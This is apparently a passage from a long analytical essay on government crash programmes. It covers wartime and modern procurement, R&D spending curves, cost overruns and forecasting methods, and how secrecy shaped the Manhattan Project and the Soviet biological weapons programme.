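Kennedy gave Apollo the highest national priority in April 1962. This probably mattered less than Groves's AAA authority, because in a peacetime economy NASA could usually buy what it wanted. Operation Warp Speed did face shortages, because vaccine makers worldwide suddenly wanted the same filters, bags and chemicals. The government used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put its suppliers' orders first. In 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked the United States for access to the raw materials it needed.

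### Paying for work that might fail

Contractors do not like to start work when they cannot estimate the cost. Nobody could have agreed a fixed price for the Manhattan Project's plants in 1942, because their designs were unfinished. The government instead paid contractors' costs, whatever they turned out to be. DuPont took a fee of only one dollar because it had been accused of profiteering in the First World War.

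Companies also worried about lawsuits. The Military Policy Committee asked the president to protect contractors against any loss or damage arising from the work. It pointed out that people might claim for injuries many years later, and that such claims would be hard to disprove. It also mentioned a very slight chance of an accident causing "the complete destruction of life within a large area", which no private company could have insured itself against.

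Paying a contractor's costs gets work started quickly but gives the contractor little reason to economise. A government can instead promise to buy the result. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of its vaccine, but only if regulators authorised it. Pfizer paid for its own trials and would have borne the loss if they had failed. The government also ordered doses from Moderna, a smaller company, and paid it to run its trials and expand production.

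Regulators authorised the two vaccines a week apart, so the comparison favours neither kind of contract. Pfizer could afford the risk, and its German partner, BioNTech, also received money from the German government. A promise to buy a successful vaccine is less useful to a company that will run out of cash before it has one. A federal declaration of March 2020 protected the makers of both vaccines from most lawsuits, much as DuPont was protected in 1942.

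### The shape of the spending

Peter Norden, an engineer at IBM, found a pattern in the number of people working on development projects over time. Analysts have since applied it to spending. Brown (2002), in *Forecasting Research & Development Program Budgets Using the Weibull Model*, derives the curve from two assumptions. A project has a fixed number of problems to solve, and the team's skill rises steadily with time. If *w* is the share of the work already done, then:

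*rate of progress = kt × (1 − w)*

Here *kt* is the team's skill at time *t*, and 1 − *w* is the work remaining. Solving this equation and multiplying by the project's total cost, *K*, gives the *Norden–Rayleigh curve*:

*E(t) = K(1 − e^(−at²))*

*E(t)* is the money spent up to time *t*, and *a*, which is half of *k*, sets the pace. Monthly spending rises at first because the team is getting better, then falls because fewer problems remain. It peaks when *at²* is one half. By then the project has spent 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, of its total, whatever the values of *a* and *K*. A government whose monthly spending has just peaked should therefore expect to pay about 61% of the bill afterwards.

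The curve also implies that reaching peak spending in half the time, for the same total cost, doubles the monthly peak. A crash programme's bill for materials and labour therefore rises steeply just when everyone is trying to hire.

The Manhattan Project's monthly accounts show that spending peaked in August 1944, at $111 million. By the end of that month the project had spent 45% of its total to the end of 1946, fairly close to the predicted 39%. But the bomb was finished in August 1945, and most of the money spent after that went on running the plants rather than on development. If only spending up to August 1945 is counted, the share is 57%, which fits the prediction poorly.

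August 1944 may not be the best month to use, because spending was just over $70 million in both July and September, and the August peak may partly reflect when bills arrived. The next most expensive month was April, at $93 million. If April was the true peak, the project had by then spent only 29% of the longer total or 36% of the shorter one.

Peak monthly spending is a more revealing test than the percentage. A Norden–Rayleigh curve that totals $2.19 billion and peaks two years after Groves took over would reach about $55 million a month, but actual spending averaged $86 million a month from April to September 1944. Spending was far more concentrated than the curve predicts, probably because the project was building several enormous factories at once as well as solving problems.

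The curve does not fit many ordinary defence programmes either. In a study of 37 of them cited by Brown, it fitted only 52%. One reason is that the curve cannot represent the very low spending some programmes have in their first few years, as the American bomb effort did. Brown prefers the Weibull curve, a more flexible version that can start later and peak earlier or later. When compared with the budgets of 128 completed programmes, its forecasts were on average 60% better than the simpler curve's, though still far from exact.

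### Where money could not buy time

Groves could hire more carpenters but not more scientists as able as John von Neumann. According to GovAI, the implosion bomb probably would not have been ready in time without von Neumann, Edward Teller and the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky. Training scientists of that quality takes far longer than the war lasted. Parallel development makes the shortage worse, because every route needs its own experts.

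Some tests also have to follow others. The first plutonium samples, which scientists had made in particle accelerators, did not show the impurity that ruled out the gun design. Scientists could discover the problem only after a reactor had produced some plutonium, and by then the Hanford plant was under construction. Operation Warp Speed could pay for very large vaccine trials, which recorded enough infections for a comparison sooner than small trials would have. But American regulators wanted two months of observation after the last dose for at least half the volunteers, and more money could not shorten that wait.

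The wartime centrifuge shows a different limit, because its early lead in funding did not solve its mechanical problems. In 1941 officials favoured it and gave it nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia had already separated chlorine isotopes in a centrifuge, but his machines vibrated at certain speeds, sometimes so badly that they risked shaking apart. By autumn 1942 they were achieving only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, and the motors, shafts and bearings of the industrial version kept breaking. The Military Policy Committee cut the work back to research that November, and Groves ended it in January 1944.

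After the war, Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, prisoners in the Soviet Union, solved the problem by balancing the spinning tube on a needle, holding it loosely so that it could centre itself, and driving it with electromagnetic fields. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, reports an argument by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy researcher then at Princeton, that these changes fixed nearly all the mechanical faults of the wartime machines. Engineers had known most of the techniques since about 1900. On this view, the Americans could have built a working centrifuge during the war but settled too early on the wrong design.

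*The American Gas Centrifuge* (Waters, 2003) compares the largest wartime centrifuge with Zippe's. The wartime machine had a tube almost 3.5 metres long, weighed about a tonne and a half and ran on a steam turbine. Zippe's tube was 33 centimetres long, with walls less than a millimetre thick, and used under 10 watts. It did 45% as much separation as the larger machine, or nearly five times as much per metre of tube. In theory, doubling a centrifuge's length doubles its output, but doubling its rim speed multiplies the output by sixteen.

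The wartime centrifuges were better than their reputation, however. Reed found in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that by early 1944 engineers had tested a full-size prototype at close to production speed, and that pilot units had come close to the enrichment theory predicted. Waters adds that one of the shorter machines ran for 93 days, although the long one failed for reasons nobody established.

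Even so, cancelling the centrifuge probably did not delay the bomb. The physicist Harold Urey had estimated that a plant making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would need 40,000 to 50,000 machines. The manufacturer, Westinghouse, offered to make 1,000 a month, so the order would have taken more than three years to fill. A better design in 1941 might have changed that estimate, but Zippe and his colleagues, working without a wartime deadline, took years to find one.

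The episode also shows a gap in the project's parallel development. Groves and his predecessors paid for several methods but usually entrusted each to a single leader, such as Lawrence for electromagnetic separation and Beams for the centrifuge. Wellerstein asks what would happen if that person took the research in the wrong direction. Several organisations worked on centrifuges, but they mostly divided the tasks between them rather than trying rival designs. A second team starting from scratch might have found a better design, though it would have needed some of the same scarce experts.

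After the war, American officials took the failure as evidence that centrifuges were not worth pursuing. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, writes that the United States led the field and then abandoned the technology while it was still immature. Work continued in Europe and the Soviet Union, and in 1958 Zippe went to Beams's university to show the Americans how to make centrifuges work.

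## Why costs exceed their estimates

The managers of the Manhattan Project knew that haste would be expensive but still underestimated the cost. In December 1942, when Roosevelt gave his final approval, the Military Policy Committee expected the programme to cost $400 million. By August 1945 it had cost about $1.76 billion. Earlier estimates were much less accurate.

| Date | What the estimate covered | Estimate | Actual cost | Actual cost ÷ estimate |
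|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | Uranium-235 plant (MAUD Committee) | $20 million | At least $870 million | More than 40 |
| November 1941 | Uranium-235 plant (US Academy panel) | $50–100 million | At least $870 million | 9 to 17 |
| December 1942 | Gaseous diffusion plant | $150 million | About $455 million | 3 |
| December 1942 | Whole programme | $400 million | About $1.76 billion | 4.4 |

Inflation explains little of the overrun. Consumer prices rose by about a tenth between 1942 and 1945, so in constant prices the programme still cost about four times the December 1942 estimate.

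The earliest estimates were so poor because they were the product of two unknown numbers, the amount of uranium-235 a bomb needed and the amount of machinery needed to separate each kilogram. The MAUD Committee also expected running costs of $1.4 million per bomb. GovAI puts the true figure at about $97 million, or 70 times as much. The gap arose partly because the American bomb used five or six times as much uranium-235 as the committee had assumed. The committee's estimate of running costs per kilogram was also 12 to 14 times too low.

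The Manhattan Project's time estimates were much more accurate than its cost estimates. The first test, on 16 July 1945, came about two weeks later than the Military Policy Committee had hoped. GovAI attributes this partly to the project's huge budget, which let managers spend more on any part that fell behind. This kept the project close to schedule but raised its cost.

### How common overruns are

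Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, has collected records of more than 16,000 of them. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, they come from over 20 fields and 136 countries and date back to 1910. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Gardner, Flyvbjerg's co-author, says that just under half of projects finish on budget, only 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the benefits their planners promised.

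Nine out of ten very large projects exceed their budgets, according to *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014). A Cato Institute article adds that about one in ten is on time and one in ten delivers its benefits, and concludes that roughly one in a thousand succeeds on all three counts. But multiplying the three fractions is valid only if the failures are independent. A late project pays its staff for longer, so lateness and overspending tend to go together, and the true success rate is probably higher.

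In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Flyvbjerg and Bester studied 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, from 1927 to 2013. They divided each project's actual cost by the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after allowing for inflation. On average, roads cost 24% more than estimated, railways 40% more and dams 85% more.

These averages combine moderate overruns on most projects with huge ones on a few, such as the Sydney Opera House, which cost fifteen times its estimate. They are therefore a poor guide to how far over budget any one project might go.

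The sample covers bridges, tunnels, buildings and power plants, but no weapons or spacecraft, so its findings may not apply to state-directed technology programmes. American audits suggest that military technology programmes are no better at keeping to their estimates. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the combined estimates for 30 major weapon programmes had risen by $49.3 billion in a year. Sentinel, the Air Force's new intercontinental missile, accounted for 73% of the increase (Bertuca, 2025, *GAO tallies nearly $50B in Pentagon weapons cost growth, increased delays*). That is about $36 billion for Sentinel and an average of less than $500 million for each of the other 29.

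### Telling the causes apart

Several different failures can produce the same overrun, so the final bill alone will not identify the cause.

| Cause | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest optimism | Planners imagine the work going smoothly | Estimates are too low even when nobody gains from a low figure |
| Deliberate understatement | Promoters quote a low price to win approval | Their private estimates are higher than their public ones |
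| Change of scope | The government asks for something bigger or different | The original design would have cost about what planners said |
| Immature technology | A key part does not work yet | Overruns are largest in the newest parts |
| Concurrency | Builders start before the design is finished | Much of the extra money goes on redoing finished work |

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, concludes that cost estimates are biased, through either optimism or deliberate understatement. In his records, estimates are too low more often than too high, and the errors have not shrunk over time. He argues that poor data and bad luck, which planners often blame, don't explain this pattern, because random errors would make about as many estimates too high as too low, and better data and methods would have reduced the errors.

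Costs may also exceed estimates because governments tend to choose projects whose costs have been underestimated, a possibility that Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge. Suppose a government considers many projects, each of which would cost $100 million. Unbiased planners estimate a third of them at $80 million, a third at $100 million and a third at $120 million, so their estimates are right on average. If the government rejects the projects estimated at $120 million, the rest have an average estimate of $90 million and will cost 11% more than that. It is hard to know how much of the record of overruns this explains, because rejected projects have no final cost to compare with their estimates.

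The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave an example of honest optimism from a team he belonged to, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they would need between 18 and 30 months. When a colleague asked about similar teams, one member, an expert on curriculum projects, recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had not used this information in the estimate he had just made. The team carried on and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result.

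Deliberate understatement is harder to prove, because an honest optimist could give the same estimate. Flyvbjerg expects deliberate understatement to matter most where competition for money is fierce. Before the Channel Tunnel was built, its private owner told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). The overrun was 80%. The owner clearly gained from a low figure, but that doesn't prove anyone knew it was wrong.

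The early atomic bomb estimates appear to have been made in good faith, since nobody had built a uranium enrichment plant before and there were no past costs to work from. The December 1942 estimate is harder to judge. The gaseous diffusion plant relied on immature technology and was built while that technology was still being developed, and no one can say how much each factor added to the cost.

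Immature technology remains a common problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined a purchasing route the Pentagon created for projects it expects to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that used this route started with immature technologies. Across the Pentagon's major programmes, the average time to deliver a first capability has risen to more than 12 years.

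Officials blame Sentinel's cost overruns on construction work, not on the missile itself, according to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026). The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the infrastructure built for Minuteman III, the missile that Sentinel will replace, but found that much of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to dig 450 new silos.

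The original estimate was probably just optimistic. Although new silos look like a change of scope, the Air Force always needed working silos, and only its knowledge of the old ones changed. The new technology has also caused trouble. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) found that Sentinel's software was behind schedule and that its launch facilities still had no final design, more than five years after development began.

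### Forecasting from similar projects

Kahneman's expert had the information needed for a good forecast but did not think to use it. *Reference-class forecasting* requires planners to use such information. They find a group of similar finished projects, work out how far each exceeded its estimate, and adjust their own estimate accordingly. Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky developed the theory behind it in the 1970s.

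Suppose that engineers expect a new laboratory to cost $2 billion. The government finds ten finished laboratories of the same kind. The best came in 5% under its estimate. The others had overruns of 0%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 110% and 250%. Eight of the ten stayed at or below 60%, so a government that wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should set aside:

*$2 billion × (1 + 0.60) = $3.2 billion*

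If it accepts an even chance of staying within budget, it can use the middle overrun on the list, about 25%, and budget $2.5 billion. For a 90% chance, it needs $4.2 billion. To take a real example, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) recommends that planners of an urban railway add 68% to their estimate if they will accept only a 10% risk of an overrun.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes the official guidance, under which planners add a percentage to their cost estimates based on the record of past projects. Hong Kong has also tried the method on major roads.

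Reference class forecasting is probably more open to bias than Flyvbjerg suggests. He argues that it avoids both optimism and deliberate understatement because it doesn't rely on planners' opinions of their own project. But planners still choose which past projects count as similar, and promoters who want a low figure can choose cheap ones. They can also argue that their project is better than average and needs a smaller addition to its estimate. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that such adjustments can bring the bias back, and accepts them only on strong evidence.

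Novelty makes the costs of state-directed programmes harder to estimate. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), forecasting from past projects can fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any on record. In 1941 the closest precedents for an enrichment plant were probably chemical works. Even if one of those had overrun by 250%, applying the same overrun to the MAUD Committee's $20 million estimate would have given $70 million, less than a tenth of the actual cost.

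### Which estimate to count from

Flyvbjerg and Bester measure overruns against the estimate at final approval, which Roosevelt gave for the atomic bomb in December 1942. By that measure, the bomb cost about four times its estimate. The uranium plants alone cost more than forty times the MAUD report's earlier estimate for them. Both figures are correct, and people who want to make a programme look well or badly run can usually find an estimate that suits them.

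The Nunn–McCurdy Act requires the Pentagon to compare the cost per unit of major American weapons with an official baseline. The Pentagon must notify Congress when that cost grows 15% over the current baseline. The Washington Times (2026) reports that growth of 25% or more also requires notice. At 25% the breach is critical, and the defence secretary must end the programme or certify that it is essential and has no cheaper alternative. The Pentagon must also prepare new cost estimates and milestones, according to CRS's *Defense Primer* (2026).

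The Sentinel ICBM programme had a critical cost breach in January 2024. National Security Journal's *'Cost Crisis'* puts the increase at 81%, to $141 billion, which implies a baseline of about $78 billion. That total assumes changes to the programme. Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050* puts the cost without those changes at nearly $160 billion, which is more than twice the baseline. Neither total includes the warhead, for which Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* gives an official estimate of $15.9 billion.

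The Pentagon let Sentinel continue in July 2024 but withdrew its approval for full development until the Air Force restructured the programme. In February 2026 GAO still put the cost at "at least $141 billion" and called the actual figure uncertain. The first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. The head of the programme told Defense One (2026) that GAO's report was out of date and that he was confident in the new schedule and cost. But in September Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the new cost figures were not ready. On 5 December the Pentagon was close to approving full development again, according to *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026).

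Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, has no published design, so nobody can calculate its cost growth. President Trump said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and take three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised the figure to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, estimated the cost at $1.2 trillion.

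The Pentagon's and CBO's estimates for Golden Dome differ by about $1 trillion, but this gap is not an overrun. The Pentagon's figure covers about ten years, while CBO's covers twenty (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*). CBO also described its system as "one illustrative approach", not the government's plan (Hussein, 2026). About 60% of CBO's total would pay for weapons in orbit that shoot down missiles, and according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system could cost*, the Pentagon may intend something more limited.

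NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports Guetlein's complaint to lawmakers that outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", which is a crude form of reference-class forecasting. He may be right that newer technology is cheaper, but planners nearly always have some reason to think the old record does not apply to them. Meanwhile, work has started. Congress has provided about $25 billion for missile defence, according to *CBO Tells Merkley* from Senator Merkley's office, and in November 2026 the project's deputy director told reporters that a temporary federal budget was not slowing it down (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

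The total cost of Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, depends on the start date used. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) projects about $105 billion from 2017 to a first landing in 2028, but NASA had started work on the rocket and crew capsule years before 2017. This projection alone is not enough to measure how much costs have grown. Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing, so Artemis is cheaper but much slower.

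Dreier notes that for most of its life Artemis has received roughly the same amount each year, whatever problems its engineers faced. This flat funding may have made the programme more expensive. In a 1991 CBO study, *Large Nondefense R&D Projects in the Budget*, Moore and Webre warned that annual spending caps would raise the total cost of big projects. Development needs more money in some years than others, and a project that cannot get the extra money when it needs it still has to pay its staff while they wait.

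The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, supply most of their contributions as finished components. Each pays its own manufacturers at its own prices, so the members do not share a single budget in the usual sense. When they signed their agreement in 2006, the usual estimate for construction was about €5 billion. By 2016 it was closer to €20 billion. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed a new schedule that added about €5 billion and moved the main fusion experiments from 2035 to 2039.

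### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating costs could be useful. He studied 11 development projects in the 1960s and argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ability to solve them. If they knew the true difficulties, they would never start. Once committed, they find solutions and often gain unexpected benefits. Hirschman called this the *hiding hand* because it hides the obstacles until it is too late to turn back.

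The hiding hand fits the atomic bomb quite well, since the MAUD Committee's low price may have helped to get the programme started.

Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's claim on his larger sample. If Hirschman were right about typical projects, benefits would exceed their estimates by at least as much as costs did. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) reports that costs were on average 39% higher than expected, while benefits were 10% lower. According to Flyvbjerg and Bester, higher benefits did not make up for higher costs in 80% of projects. Exceptions include Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than expected but produced 90% more benefits. Replying to three critics in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Flyvbjerg agreed that the hiding hand exists but maintained that it does not describe typical projects.

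His data are convincing about what is typical, but they have limits. Only 327 of the 2,062 projects had figures for both costs and benefits, and in that group the average cost overrun was 53%, not 39%. Flyvbjerg and Bester included every project for which they could find reliable data, so the sample is not random. They suspect that badly run projects hide their records, which would make the sample understate overruns. But famous failures also attract auditors and researchers, which would make it overstate them.

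They also usually measured benefits in the first year of operation. That works reasonably well for counting railway passengers, but it would miss skills, new industries and other gains that take decades to appear, which were part of what interested Hirschman. The first-year benefit of a Moon landing is even less clear.

A project can also disappoint its planners and still be worth building. If planners expect costs of $100 million and benefits of $200 million, a project with average errors will cost $139 million and produce benefits of $180 million, a gain of $41 million. If they had expected benefits of only $120 million, the same errors would turn an apparent gain of $20 million into a loss of $31 million. Underestimation lets both projects begin, whereas an accurate forecast would have stopped only the second. Hirschman's argument is therefore strongest when officials would reject a good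 project even after seeing honest figures for its costs and benefits.

### Why the Human Genome Project was different

The Human Genome Project finished early and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute, less than an early estimate of $3 billion.

The genome centres' work was unusually easy to divide and repeat. Moore and Webre observed that large research projects typically spend years building expensive equipment before they produce any scientific results. The centres could instead start with small machines, sequence one stretch of DNA and see how much it cost. The next stretch was much the same, so they could correct their estimates as they went and buy better machines when these became available. A problem at one centre did not stop the others.

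The researchers also had some freedom to decide when the project was finished. They declared it complete in 2003, with about 92% of the genome sequenced. Most of the rest was highly repetitive DNA that the technology of the time could not read, and other scientists did not finish sequencing it until 2022. The gaps did little harm to most users of the sequence, whereas an incomplete Moon rocket would not have worked.

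Repeating the same process many times does not by itself keep costs down. The Manhattan Project's gaseous diffusion plant had thousands of similar stages, but they all depended on the same unproven barrier. The Human Genome Project's scientists already had a slow and expensive way to sequence DNA when they began, and needed only to make it faster and cheaper.

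## What secrecy does to a programme

Governments usually keep programmes secret to deny information to their rivals. But secrecy also takes a programme out of ordinary budget control and limits what the people inside it can question. The Manhattan Project was much more successful at keeping information from Congress than from the Soviet Union.

### What the workers knew

*Compartmentalisation* means giving each worker only the information their task requires. Most people at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know they were helping to make a bomb. They could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum, and nobody could travel between sites without General Groves's permission.

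Groves also controlled the people who enforced these rules. Major John Lansdale, who ran the project's counter-intelligence, asked each regional army command to choose an officer who would report directly to Lansdale, bypassing the local commander. In practice Lansdale's group answered to Groves, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

Many scientists hated compartmentalisation. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where they could discuss each other's work, because he thought they could not solve the hardest problems otherwise. Compartmentalisation could also be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to persuade the army to let someone tell them about the danger.

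Very few people could see the whole of the Manhattan Project. In June 1943 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, claimed to be one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about it. He was exaggerating, since Roosevelt, Bush, Conant and Groves all knew, as did the scientists at Los Alamos. But even Roosevelt may not have followed it closely. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves said he did not know whether the president had ever asked about progress, though Bush saw Roosevelt from time to time and kept him informed.

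Compartmentalisation also limited dissent. A pipefitter at Hanford who did not know the plant was for a bomb could not ask whether the country still needed the bomb.

### Hiding the money from Congress

Roosevelt's discretionary funds could not pay for factories, so Congress had to vote the money without most of its members knowing what it was for. In February 1945, Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) that the money came from the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers and from a fund he supervised called "Expediting Production". He and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had mentioned the project to a House subcommittee in closed sessions, but only in general terms. Stimson had also spoken to the Speaker of the House and other leaders.

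Harry Truman, then a senator, came close to uncovering the project in 1943. His committee was investigating waste in war production, and its staff had asked about a plant at Pasco, near Hanford. Stimson telephoned him on 17 June to say that the plant was part of a very important secret development. According to the transcript in *Truman* (2005), Truman replied that Stimson need not tell him anything else. The committee later decided to visit the site anyway, but the War Department refused. Truman did not receive a full account of the bomb until he became president in April 1945.

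Congressman Albert Engel was harder to put off. He had heard stories of waste, and early in 1944 he insisted on seeing the project, but Patterson talked him out of it. A year later Patterson asked another House subcommittee for permission to move more money into the project. He told its members that the project had already cost $1.2 billion but refused to answer several other questions. They did not object, but Engel did when he found out. At a meeting with Patterson and Groves, he threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more.

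Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know what the project was for, but assured them that Bush supported it and that the country's most capable companies were doing the work. Afterwards he recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and factories, and letting two senators and two congressmen tour the main sites.

Such a breakdown might have shown Engel that a road was overpriced, but not whether the project needed several kinds of enrichment plant, or that spending had already reached three times the December 1942 estimate for the whole programme. The congressmen had to judge the project by the reputations of the people running it. Those people did produce a bomb, but Congress would have heard much the same assurances about a secret project that was failing.

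Members of Congress noticed the project despite its secrecy. Patterson pointed out that it employed about 120,000 people and had struggled to recruit them, so rumours were bound to spread. He described a "growing restlessness and impatience" among members who could get no official information.

### What the Soviet Union learned anyway

The secrecy around the American bomb programme seems to have held against Germany, whose captured physicists were astonished by the news of Hiroshima. It failed against the Soviet Union, and the effort to hide the work was a clue. American physicists began withholding papers on fission in 1940. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, who would soon write to Stalin, noticed in foreign journals that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb.

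Spies then gave the Soviet Union the details. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, worked on gaseous diffusion in New York and then on implosion at Los Alamos. In 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately passed on information about implosion. Compartmentalisation did little to stop them because both worked at Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss the whole weapon.

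David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, estimates that espionage brought the first Soviet test forward by one or two years, to 1949. It saved no more time than that because Soviet engineers still had to find scarce uranium and build reactors and factories. Soviet secrecy also made the stolen information less useful, because only Kurchatov and a few others could see it, and many of their colleagues repeated work that the Americans had already done.

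The United States also published a good deal itself. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the army released Henry Smyth's official account of the project. Gosling describes it as general information meant to satisfy public curiosity without disclosing atomic secrets. That is true of the bomb's design, since the Smyth Report did not mention implosion, but it did explain which methods of enriching uranium had worked and that reactors at Hanford made plutonium, so a rival could avoid some dead ends. The Soviet government had the report translated and printed, which made it available to Soviet scientists who were not allowed to read the spies' reports.

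Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on biological weapons for the United States during the Second World War, published an article and a book about them in the late 1940s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that some Soviet weapons scientists later said these publications were the main reason their government expanded its own programme in the 1950s. The Pentagon later published designs for small bombs that would spread germs, and Soviet engineers copied them almost directly.

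### Expansion under a treaty

In November 1969 the United States announced that it would end its biological weapons programme. Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons. The American and Soviet governments negotiated the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. Countries signed the treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

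*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It did so partly because scientists needed money. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the leadership, wanted to catch up in genetic engineering. He reportedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Raymond Zilinskas is not certain the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Milton Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential promoter.

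The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, spread across the defence, agriculture and health ministries and Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian agency. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Despite the work on antibiotic-resistant microbes, the stockpiles still contained no genetically engineered strains in 1990.

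The purpose of the weapons is still unclear. Soviet bombers could have dropped them on Europe or China but could not have reached the mainland United States, apart from Alaska. A presentation by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, raises the possibility that this was a weapons-buying programme "run amok". Weak delivery plans would normally be a reason to question such a large research effort, but few people could see both the plans and the research.

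### Who believed the Americans were cheating

All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. According to CISSM, the KGB never presented any evidence. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude, but others may have believed them. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, though they may not have told their subordinates.

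From 1965 the FBI and the army tried to mislead the Soviet Union about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to encourage the false belief that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out about the agent's messages until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Secrecy had kept the deception from officials who could have pointed out how dangerous it was.

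Historians disagree about how much harm the deception did. The Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the deception might have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The deception does not appear in Soviet leadership documents from 1986 to 1992. Both judgements could be right, because false reports might have influenced which weapons the Soviet Union made but not its decision to break the treaty.

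### Secrets within the programme

Biopreparat had a different cover story for each level of its staff. The public version was that its institutes did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of their work. Many employees heard a second version, that the institutes were developing defences against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. CISSM counts 30 of them among the 4,200 staff at Vector, a virus institute in Siberia.

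More people must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradskij, one of the leading scientists, thought only a child could have failed to see it. But it was hard for them to object to something they were not supposed to know. Biopreparat scientists said nobody told them about the treaty. The newspaper *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles setting out what it banned.

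Senior officials were not much better informed. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested giving the United States some information about biological weapons. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected, and the ministry gave way within a week (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). Later that year Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, brought the foreign ministry an official reply to Western accusations. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, told him that he knew "none of what is written here is true".

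By then, according to CISSM, only four people knew everything: Yazov; the head of the KGB; the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev; and Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Communist Party. But even Gorbachev may not have known everything. Zaikov sent him a summary of the programme in May 1990, which Hoffman found very selective. Hoffman concluded that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world.

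### How many people worked on it

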